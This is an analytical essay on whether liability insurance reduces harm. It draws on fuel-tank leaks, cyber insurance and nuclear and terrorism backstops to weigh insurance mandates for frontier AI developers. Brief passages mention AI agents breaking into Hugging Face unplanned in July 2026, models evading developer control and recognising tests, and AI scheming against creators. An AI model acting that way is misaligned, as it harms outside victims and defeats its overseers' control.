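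Trout also credits insurers' safety engineers with much of a 50 per cent fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Laws passed in the 1910s had made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and most employers insured against the cost. Changes in machinery and the mix of jobs over those two decades may also explain part of the fall. Ben-Shahar and Logue mention more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's own injury record, especially at larger companies. The difference by company size fits actuarial practice, because actuaries give a small employer's record little weight, so an improvement does little to lower its premium.

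### Underground fuel tanks

The best evidence comes from American petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, which corrode and can contaminate drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a state fund to pay for leaks. An owner typically paid the fund about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old bare steel, and a fuel tax covered most of the funds' costs.

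By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. The difference between the states made a good natural experiment because owners did not choose their system. If they had, careful owners might have picked private insurance, making it look more effective than it was.

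Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 Zurich's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing them early cost the owner about $2,700, so it was worth doing. Under a state fund, the owner would have spent the $2,700 and saved nothing in premiums.

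| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards made owners upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Across about 26,000 sites, that is 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 each, cleaning them up would have cost $400 million.

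About half of this extra improvement over Illinois came from Michigan stations that stayed open throughout. They stopped accumulating old tanks, while the number of tanks over 20 years old at similar stations in Illinois rose by 31 per cent. The other half came from stations that closed. Those in Michigan had leaked more often than those in Illinois, although the share of stations that closed was no larger. We would expect both changes if owners were responding to the price of insuring an old tank.

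The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan started with more old tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.51 per 100 sites. The actual rate was 0.95 lower, which implies about 2,000 leaks prevented instead of 3,200.

Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because Zurich raised premiums by 10 to 20 per cent after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners hid them, because the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the ground whenever a tank closed. A bigger weakness is that only one state in the study changed its system, so something else about Michigan might explain part of the result. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues called for similar studies there.

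The study compares insurance priced by risk with a state fund that charged everyone the same, so it doesn't show what owners would have done with no insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that the usual alternatives, fines and safety rules, work poorly for small stations because owners can declare bankruptcy to escape fines and the state has too few inspectors to enforce the rules.

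### Monitored drivers and polluting factories

Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied an American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it briefly track their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and Trout reports that those who accepted then became about 30 per cent safer.

Tracking reduces harm only if it makes people drive more safely. Suppose drivers who refuse tracking have five crashes per 100 drivers a year, while those who accept would have had four without it. Tracking cuts the four to 2.8. Tracked drivers then crash 44 per cent less than those who refused, and the insurer could fairly charge them 44 per cent less. But tracking prevented only 1.2 crashes per 100 drivers, and the rest of the gap existed before tracking began.

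The study measured drivers while the insurer was monitoring them and their future premiums depended on what it recorded. Drivers may return to their old habits once monitoring ends, so insurers may have to keep monitoring them for the reduction to last.

Some studies compare people or companies with more and less insurance, and their results are mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that wider car insurance coverage in the United States led to more traffic deaths, a clear case of moral hazard. But Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers, which found that an insurance requirement improved environmental outcomes. Many of the drillers were judgment-proof, which left room for improvement.

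Studies of Chinese pollution liability insurance also disagree. Trout cites Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the insurance can worsen companies' environmental performance, and Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) as evidence of a weak improvement at best. This may be partly because liability insurers have little reason to police everyday emissions that nobody sues over.

Trout thinks insurers do little about small, frequent pollution but work hard to prevent catastrophes, among which he counts leaking storage tanks. The Michigan leaks do not fit his definition of a catastrophe, which is a rare loss above $100 million. They cost about $125,000 each, and each year before the change, one site in 15 had a leak. The tank study is therefore good evidence that insurers can reduce common, moderate losses, such as the mistakes of a removal firm's booking agent, but weak evidence about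 catastrophes.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI and the sceptics' best example. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers tried for more than two decades to reduce their clients' risk and largely failed.

Cyber insurers made only shallow checks, usually through a long questionnaire that often missed how a client had set up its defences. One common question is whether the client uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A company that uses it for email but not for administrators' accounts might honestly answer yes. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics company, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed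 to use multi-factor authentication widely but had protected only its firewall with it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue defend accepting clients' answers and checking them only after a claim. If two clients in 100 make a claim each year, the insurer pays to investigate two applications instead of 100. The threat of losing cover may keep most applicants honest, but it does not help clients who misunderstand a question, and the insurer discovers their mistake only after an attack.

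Better checks were available, but competition discouraged insurers from using them. Clients and their brokers disliked intrusive assessments, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose the sale. Without good information about each client's defences, insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.

Insurers also lacked the data to learn which defences worked. State laws required companies to disclose breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many victims kept quiet to protect their reputations. Anaesthetists had learned from their insurers' closed claims, but cyber insurers' claims files often didn't record which defences the client had in place, partly because insurers' lawyers discouraged written findings.

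Hackers also adapt, unlike corroding fuel tanks. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced a surge of ransomware claims that they had not expected from their past data. Insurers then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Insurance may even have encouraged the attackers. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that ransoms paid by insurers fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which in turn increase demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute their suggestion that insurers sometimes raise risks on purpose. Kidnap insurance creates a similar danger, but Trout reports that insurers have worked hard to contain it. Only a few firms sell kidnap cover, so each suffers if a generous ransom tempts more kidnappers. In a market with many insurers, most of the losses from later attacks would fall on rivals of the firm that paid the ransom.

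The ransomware losses made insurers stricter. According to Trout, they came to require the same defences, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder). Some now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly form. A scan can find an unprotected server the client has forgotten, but it reveals less about what happens inside the network.

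CSIS says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but also that insurers never built the means to verify their clients' defences. These claims are hard to reconcile. If both are true, insurers had a strong influence on what companies said they were doing, but less on what they did.

Some of the defences insurers require clearly work. In 2023 Microsoft researchers estimated that multi-factor authentication made an account about 99 per cent less likely to be broken into. The benefit looks much smaller for whole companies. Also in 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that companies using it throughout were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. An attacker who can't log in can still exploit a software flaw or trick an employee. The Marsh figure is also only a correlation,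 and companies with this defence probably have others too.

Neither figure measures how much insurers contributed. Fear of ransomware led companies to improve their security whether or not an insurer asked, and technology companies were making multi-factor authentication easier to use. A fair test would compare companies whose insurers required multi-factor authentication with similar companies whose insurers did not.

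Trout points out that cyber insurers' loss ratios have returned to their pre-pandemic level. This shows that the business is profitable again, but not that attacks do less harm. If an insurer pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums, its loss ratio is 70 per cent. If it doubles its prices and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 35 per cent.

### Mutuals and specialised insurers

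Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure. These members share the savings when the insurer prevents a loss. They know their industry well enough to spot a careless member, and they have a reason to complain because they help pay for that member's losses. However, the evidence is mostly case studies of insurers that did well, and careful companies may be more likely to form a mutual.

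Factory mutuals also had an advantage that a mutual of AI companies would lack. They insured their members' own mills, and an owner whose mill burned down lost customers and months of work that the policy might not replace. Harm from AI often falls on people outside the company. A liability mutual can save its members money by preventing that harm, but also by making it harder for victims to win in court. Trout's examples include insurers of law firms and police departments, which are a better guide to AI than the factory mutuals because the people harmed are also outsiders.

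Investor-owned insurers can also reduce harm if they specialise. Hartford Steam Boiler did, and so do the American nuclear insurers, which employ their own engineers to inspect plants. Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be quite effective at reducing losses.

A large market share also gives an insurer more reason to invest in prevention. Suppose better equipment for a town's fire brigade would cost $100,000 and prevent $150,000 of fire damage. An insurer with a fifth of the town's policies would save only $30,000, so it wouldn't pay for the equipment, but one with four-fifths would save $120,000 and would. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention.

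But a monopoly insurer can discourage safety improvements when the liability rule is negligence. Courts often judge a company against the normal practice of its industry. If one insurer covers every AI developer and pays for research that makes a better safeguard normal, each developer that hasn't adopted the safeguard becomes easier to sue, and the insurer pays the claims. Trout concludes that such an insurer would help the worst companies reach the existing standard but might resist raising it. Under strict liability, developers are liable for the harm they cause even if they met the standard, so the insurer would not have this reason to keep it low.

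### How frontier AI compares

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude from the record of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies reduce their risks. Trout replied that the right kind of insurer could do so with some help from governments. The table compares the most advanced AI systems with the older cases.

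| Risk | What insurers could inspect | When losses appeared | Adapting adversary | Typical insurer | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill fires | Pumps, sprinklers, water supply | At once | No | Specialised mutual | Historical association |
| Boiler explosions | Plates and valves | At once, after years of wear | No | Specialist | Historical association |
| Fuel tank leaks | Age, material, leak detectors | Often after years of corrosion | No | Several commercial insurers | Comparison of three states |
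| Car crashes | Driving, through a tracking device | At once | No | Large commercial insurer | Monitored drivers became safer |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly answers on a form, later scans | Often within days or months | Yes | Many competing insurers | Some defences work, but the insurers' share is unknown |
| Frontier AI disasters | Test results and safeguards | Perhaps not until a disaster | Sometimes | Little cover available | None yet |

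Trout is more optimistic about inspection because testers can attack a live AI system thousands of times quite cheaply, whereas they can't melt down a working nuclear reactor as a test. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers rarely employ people who could examine such a system, and that clients will resist intrusive tests, as cyber insurance clients did. They add that experts have not agreed on which safeguards an insurer should demand, beyond broad ones such as audits and testing.

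Each position is reasonable for some risks. An insurer can verify that an AI agent must ask permission before moving money, much as an inspector can verify that a tank has two walls. Insurers have no comparable check for whether a new model would evade its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon, especially as advanced models often recognise tests.

Insurers also learn more quickly from some AI losses than from others. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and fairly common. Many other AI incidents go unreported, and some would be hard to attribute even with full reporting. If a criminal uses an AI system to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim's insurer may never know that AI was involved.

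Trout argues that the lack of data on catastrophes is a reason for insurance, because an insurer that could lose billions in one accident has to study the technology in advance rather than wait for claims. His conversations with people in the industry suggest that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers. But insurers can also refuse to cover such a risk, and Trout expects most of them to do that with AI unless governments intervene.

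Trout thinks adversaries are a smaller problem for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many AI failures will be accidents, but warn that even accidents will keep changing as the systems do. Trout's exception also became harder to set aside in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No human had planned the attack, but Hugging Face still faced a resourceful intruder. A safeguard that stopped earlier agents may not stop more capable ones, just as hackers learned to get around older defences.

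Frontier AI could score best on the type of insurer. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so one specialised insurer could study each of them closely. Trout proposes that those companies form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done, which would address the complaint that insurers lack expertise. His proposal fits the historical pattern, but it would require fierce rivals to let a shared insurer examine their unreleased models. The mill owners had less to hide, since a sprinkler system revealed nothing about how a mill made its cloth.

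## Compulsory insurance and government backstops

A mutual can pay out only what its members and reinsurers can afford, and the worst AI disasters would cost far more. Governments have faced the same gap with nuclear power, rocket launches and terrorism. They can require companies to carry a set amount of insurance (a mandate) or promise to pay losses above what private insurers or companies cover (a backstop). Both help victims get paid, but they make companies more careful only if a company that takes more care pays less.

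### Who pays for a reactor accident

American electricity companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could have ruined them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover, four times the most they had offered any other American industry. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

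In 1975 Congress began to replace the public money with commitments from reactor owners to pay up to $5 million per reactor toward the cost of any large accident. By the time the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, these commitments totaled $400 million and private insurance had grown to $160 million. Together they reached $560 million, so the federal indemnity for large reactors ended.

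The amounts are now much larger. The table uses July 2025 figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
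| Harm above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to pay | No fixed amount |

Owners would pay their share in instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly maximum at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. No accident has yet cost more than the site policy covers. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million.

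Sharing the cost gives each owner only a weak reason to prevent its own accidents. If an accident cost $5 billion, the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner that caused it would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of this accident by a tenth of a percentage point prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, but saves the owner of a single reactor only about $47,000 in shared payments.

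Most of the rest of the saving goes to the other owners, so they have good reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once took its unheeded warnings to a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's top two executives. Owners were motivated partly by the shared payments, but also by fear that another accident would turn the public against all of them or bring stricter regulation.

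The shared layer depends on the owners' ability to pay. When Arceneaux and colleagues tested whether eight owners could afford the payments, one was already in bankruptcy and another had a bankrupt subsidiary. If owners default, American Nuclear Insurers will advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than a fifth of a single reactor's share. A similar promise among AI developers could be even less reliable, because a disaster that frightened investors might reduce the value of every developer just when payments were due.

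### What the nuclear insurers charge for

The site policy for a single reactor costs an average of $1.1 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the limit. Insurers told Trout that they might charge an AI developer 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. The nuclear insurers set each premium by judgment because there have been too few accidents to calculate one. They consider the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually matter most, and an owner can do little to change either once the plant is running.

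A careful operating record can lower a plant's premium. After an inspection, the pool's engineers give the plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the regulator's findings and with the institute's usually confidential safety index. This suggests that the inspectors are detecting real differences in safety, but it doesn't show that surcharges prevent accidents.

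A 20 per cent surcharge on the average premium of $1.1 million would cost an owner $220,000 a year, which is too little to pay for much safety equipment. The insurers also put about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refund part of it ten years later. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a careful owner can lose it because of someone else's accident. In 2018 the insurers returned 92 per cent of the reserve premiums from 2008. At that rate, an owner paying $1.1 million would eventually get back about $760,000.

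A much stronger reason to prevent a meltdown is that it destroys the owner's reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. An AI developer whose system wrecks other people's property may not suffer a comparable loss itself. Nuclear power's safety record is therefore weak evidence that the same insurance arrangements would work for AI.

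The federal government's early pricing rewarded care even less. It charged $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of thermal capacity for $500 million in coverage. A reactor with 3 million kilowatts paid $90,000, regardless of how well trained or attentive its operators were. Trout points out that this fee could influence only the size of the reactor a company chose to build.

Size thresholds can also produce odd results. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors needed at most $74 million of liability insurance and owed no shared payments, because each reactor was below 100 megawatts. A plant with one 100-megawatt reactor needed the full $500 million policy and had to join the shared layer. Lawmakers who base AI insurance requirements on the computing power used to train a model could create a similar incentive to stay just under the threshold.

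### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure or pay for the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and, according to media reports, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

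Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a sure and fairly quick source of money, and that it has cost taxpayers very little. But a promise has value even if it has never been used, just as free fire insurance is worth something to a homeowner whose house never burns. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that exceeded the cap by $75 billion, the promise would be worth $750,000 per reactor per year, or about two-thirds of the average premium for a single-reactor site.

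In 2002, a representative of the nuclear insurers gave the Senate a better defence of the liability cap, arguing that without it very few utilities would agree to help pay for each other's accidents. This is a good reason to limit what a New York utility owes for an accident in California, but it doesn't explain why the California utility that had the accident should owe no more than the New York one.

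The cap may also affect which accidents owners try hardest to prevent. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that an owner has less financial reason to prevent a huge release of radiation than a moderate one, because its liability may be the same for both. Trout answers that companies cannot pay more than they own, so a cap set well above their assets does little harm. That is right in principle, but a reactor owner's share is at most $166 million per reactor, much less than most utilities are worth, so sharing the cost probably weakens the incentive more than the cap on the total does.

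### Rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and calculates how much insurance each one needs. It estimates how the rocket might fail, where the debris would land, who and what is there, and how much the damage would cost. It uses these estimates to calculate the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss it considers reasonably likely. A loss counts as reasonably likely if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for harm to government property and staff involved in the launch.

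A launch company must buy insurance up to the maximum probable loss, capped at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property. It can buy less if the world's insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price. Above the insurance, the government may pay claims by the public up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, which inflation has since more than doubled. Congress would have to approve the funds, and it has repeatedly renewed the authority for these payments for limited periods. The launch company is responsible for any claims beyond that.

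This method can reward care. Take a launch with only three possible sizes of accident:

| Damage to the public | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|
| $80 million | 1 in 2 million |
| $200 million | 1 in 8 million |
| $3 billion | 1 in 50 million |

The company must buy $200 million of insurance, because that is the largest loss whose probability is above the 1 in 10 million threshold. If it chooses a route over emptier sea and cuts the chance of a $200 million accident to 1 in 12 million, it needs only $80 million and pays a lower premium. But cutting the chance of the $3 billion accident from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million would not change the requirement, even though it could be the more valuable improvement.

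The figures also depend on how the FAA values harm. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office criticised the agency for still valuing each casualty at $3 million, as it had since 1988. If that value is too low, launch companies buy too little insurance and the government bears more of the risk.

The FAA can estimate such small probabilities because engineers understand how debris falls and can look up who lives underneath. Nobody has an equivalent model of an AI agent. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 million per run would take 30 million realistic test runs without a disaster. An AI version of maximum probable loss might work for a booking agent with a spending limit, because its permissions restrict the damage, but not yet for a new frontier model.

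### Terrorism insurance after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, although they had charged nothing extra for covering terrorism. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism from their policies or charged much more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, which made each dollar of cover about 276 times as expensive.

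The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and committed the government to paying most of the losses from a large attack. Under the 2019 renewal, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance concerned. The government pays 80 per cent of the rest, as long as the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, up to a yearly total of $100 billion.

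Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, and it gives them less reason to care about prevention. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums that faces $700 million of claims after an attack pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. If stronger windows had reduced the damage by $50 million, the insurer would have saved only $10 million. The Treasury can recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies, but owners with strong windows pay the surcharge too.

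The backstop helped restore the supply of cover, but there is much less evidence that it made anyone safer. Trout finds that a market for terrorism models has developed since 2001 and that insurers charge some sectors more than others. Pricing by sector does not lower an airport's premium for installing better barriers. In France, regulators set a national rate, so premiums do not vary even by sector.

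Prevention is also hard to reward because attackers choose their targets. Barriers at one building may lead them to attack the building next door, so a precaution that protects its owner may do little to reduce society's total losses. Other defences protect people besides the owner. Better screening at one airport, for example, can protect every airport its passengers fly to, but the first airport has too little reason to pay for that benefit.

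Some of the private cover in the first layer of nuclear insurance also depends on public money from this programme. Several insurers left the nuclear pool after the 2001 attacks because its policies cover terrorism at reactors. The others kept the cover, but until the 2002 Act they offered one limit for the whole industry instead of a separate limit for each site. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the pool would probably return to a single industry-wide limit if the government withdrew.

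### A mandate for the largest AI developers

Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer. Insurers could then concentrate their money on a few companies instead of covering every business that uses a model. Trout would cap liability well above what developers could pay. He suspects that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

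A drawback of exclusive liability is that a business that gave an AI agent control of a power station without any safeguards would pay nothing towards the resulting disaster. Trout thinks developers are usually better placed than their customers to prevent such harm, and increasingly so as their systems act with less human direction. This is persuasive for faults in the model, but less so when a customer switches off the safeguards.

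In his later work, Trout proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. These include attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical or biological weapons, and failures caused by AI agents in widespread use. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude these risks. Trout expects that requiring a wide range of companies to carry about $100 million of general AI cover instead would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it and would have too little at stake on each policy to study catastrophic risks closely.

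The mandate would affect rich and poor developers differently. The table uses the earlier example of a $20 million precaution that halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. It assumes that premiums fall by half of any reduction in the insurer's expected loss, and that the developer still owes whatever the policy does not pay.

| Yearly saving from the precaution | No insurance | $2 billion policy | $4 billion policy |
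|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $2 billion in assets | $10 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Developer that could pay the full $10 billion | $50 million | $45 million | $40 million |

A $2 billion policy strengthens the poorer developer's incentive, but not enough to make it buy the precaution. With $4 billion of cover, the developer just breaks even on the precaution. The richer developer's incentive falls slightly, but it would still buy the precaution in every case. A mandate therefore improves incentives most for developers that could not pay damages themselves, which would also find the insurance hardest to afford. At 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout suggests scaling the requirement for smaller developers to their level of activity.

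He would not let developers meet the requirement through captives that insure only their parents. The figures above suggest this ban would add little to a rich developer's financial incentive, which is already strong. He argues that a captive would share its parent's overconfidence and hurry to beat rivals, and would have no reason to pay for research that protects the whole industry. An outside insurer might correct those problems if it knew enough about AI to question the developer's judgment.

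Probably no one would sell the policies. Trout himself expects insurers to stop offering cover at around $500 million, well below $2 billion. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if they did not. But the nuclear pool's real capacity did not grow over six decades of mostly profitable business. Its original $60 million limit was worth $546 million in 2019 money, and it offered $450 million that year.

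A mutual would start with little money. If five developers each paid $160 million a year, the mutual would need two and a half years of premiums to pay one $2 billion claim, even with no expenses. It would have to buy reinsurance or, like the reactor owners, make its members promise to pay more after an accident. Trout accepts that it would be bad if AI development halted because nobody could buy the required policy. Others may see a refusal by every insurer as useful information about the risk.

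He also concedes that strong private oversight might discourage the government from building its own expertise. The nuclear example suggests this would be a mistake. The reactor owners' institute had influence partly because it could take its complaints to a regulator with the power to act on them.

### Public money behind AI insurers

Other proposals would give the government a larger role. Under the plan in *Reinsuring AI* (2025), developers of frontier models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. Developers would also have to adopt safety practices to qualify for cover.

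Reactor owners share the cost of very large accidents, which are too rare for an owner's record to reveal much about its safety. *Reinsuring AI* instead proposes that developers share recurring losses, which are frequent enough for an insurer to learn which developers are careful. Unless the pool based each member's charges on its own record, it would reward care no better than the state fuel-tank funds did.

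The CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI favours a backstop that the government would introduce in stages. A gradual start would give insurers and officials time to collect loss data through the federal incident database that CSIS recommends. The government would also avoid promising billions of dollars before anyone could estimate what that guarantee was worth.

A temporary government backstop may become permanent. Congress intended the terrorism insurance programme to last three years but has renewed it repeatedly. The federal indemnity for large nuclear reactors, by contrast, ended because the law reduced it automatically as private cover and shared payments grew. An AI backstop that shrank by a dollar for every dollar that private cover grew would be more likely to end than one with an expiry date, since an expiry date gives the industry an occasion to lobby for renewal.

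### A fee based on what experts believe

Trout has also proposed a scheme for risks that no insurer could cover. Before each large training run, a developer would pay the government a fee equal to the expected cost of the disasters the model might cause. An agency would put a value on each disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

The experts would have little reason to think hard or answer honestly, because the disaster might never happen and nobody could mark their answers. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it proves more common than the group predicted:

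score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

For example, suppose an agency asks 100 experts whether a planned model has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a certain disaster. The experts predict that 20 of them will say yes, but 40 do. Each yes scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and each no scores ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. At $10,000 a point, the experts who said yes each receive $6,900 and those who said no each lose $2,900. Experts can earn more by predicting the others' answers accurately.

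The method favours honesty because people tend to judge what others think partly from their own opinion. An expert who has seen worrying test results will expect more colleagues to be worried than the group expects. That expert will therefore think the group is underestimating how many people will answer "yes", which makes "yes" seem the answer most likely to earn a reward. Prelec showed that honesty is the best strategy under certain conditions, including that the expert believes enough of the others are answering honestly.

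Developers have a competing reason to lie, because low estimates reduce their fees. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and each developer's fee is that cost multiplied by the average probability estimated by 100 respondents, five of whom are developers. If everyone says 1 per cent, each developer pays $100 million. If the five developers say zero instead, the average falls to 0.95 per cent and each saves $5 million, far more than they would earn from the survey for answering honestly.

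Trout suggests much larger rewards, or leaving a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee. With the second change, a developer that lies alone lowers its rivals' fees but not its own. The five developers could still each save about $4 million by agreeing to lie together, so he would impose heavy fines for collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. He would also ban developers from surveying the experts just before the official survey, since the scoring relies on people not knowing what the others think.

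If a developer's answers affect only its rivals' fees, it may also be tempted to exaggerate the danger to hurt those rivals. The survey rewards would have to be large enough to outweigh that temptation too.

The scoring method rewards experts for sincere opinions, but experts can sincerely share a mistake. It is also unclear how the fee would reward an individual developer's precautions. Trout's sample question is about the danger of a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends basing the fee on that amount. Two developers using equal computing power would then pay the same fee even if their safeguards differed, which is the fault he finds in the old nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to see how each one's safeguards worked.

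His proposed use for the money is more promising. The government would add to developers' own contributions to safety research under a formula called quadratic financing, which takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. In an earlier example, a $30 million research project would save each of five companies $10 million, so none would fund it alone. Under this formula, five contributions of $1.2 million produce $30 million, with the government supplying $24 million. If one company drops out, total funding falls to $19.2 million and the project fails, so each has a strong reason to contribute. The scheme needs protection against fraud, because one company posing as five could collect the same public money.

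### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors to cover disasters by issuing catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds receive a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used them for earthquake cover in 2020.

The interest rate on an AI developer's bonds could depend on safety. A developer might pay 10 per cent a year on $500 million of bonds, but 8 per cent if independent assessors rated its safeguards highly, saving it $10 million a year. As with insurance, much of that saving would reward the developer for reducing investors' uncertainty. If the safeguards halved a 1 per cent annual chance of losing the whole $500 million, investors' expected loss would fall by only $2.5 million a year.

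The assessors would face the same conflict as other certifiers if the developer chose and paid them. Investors would also need a clear rule for when they lose their money. An earthquake bond can use the magnitude and location that seismologists record, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI disaster. A bond that paid out whenever a cyberattack cost more than $5 billion would be easy to settle, but it would depend mostly on the behaviour of criminals and other companies, so the developer would get little credit for its own safeguards.

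### Bailouts, blame and extinction

The possibility that the government will rescue a developer after a disaster can weaken all these schemes. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon an important industry or leave disaster victims without help. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose from a disaster. If the $6 billion company from the earlier example sees an even chance that the government would pay its liabilities and leave its owners unharmed, its yearly saving from the $20 million precaution falls from $30 million to $15 million, so it does not buy it.

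The government can avoid much of this problem by paying victims' claims at once and then recovering the money from the company, even if that leaves shareholders with nothing. This would be harder if hospitals and the armed forces relied on the company's systems. A formal backstop with a fee is better than a free, unspoken guarantee, but the fee restores the lost incentive only if it falls when the developer takes more care.

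Whoever runs a backstop also needs to identify the accident and the company responsible. At Three Mile Island, everyone knew which reactor had failed and who owned it. The insurers had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents with young children to leave. The nuclear policy covers almost anyone who contributed to the accident, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator or a valve maker was at fault.

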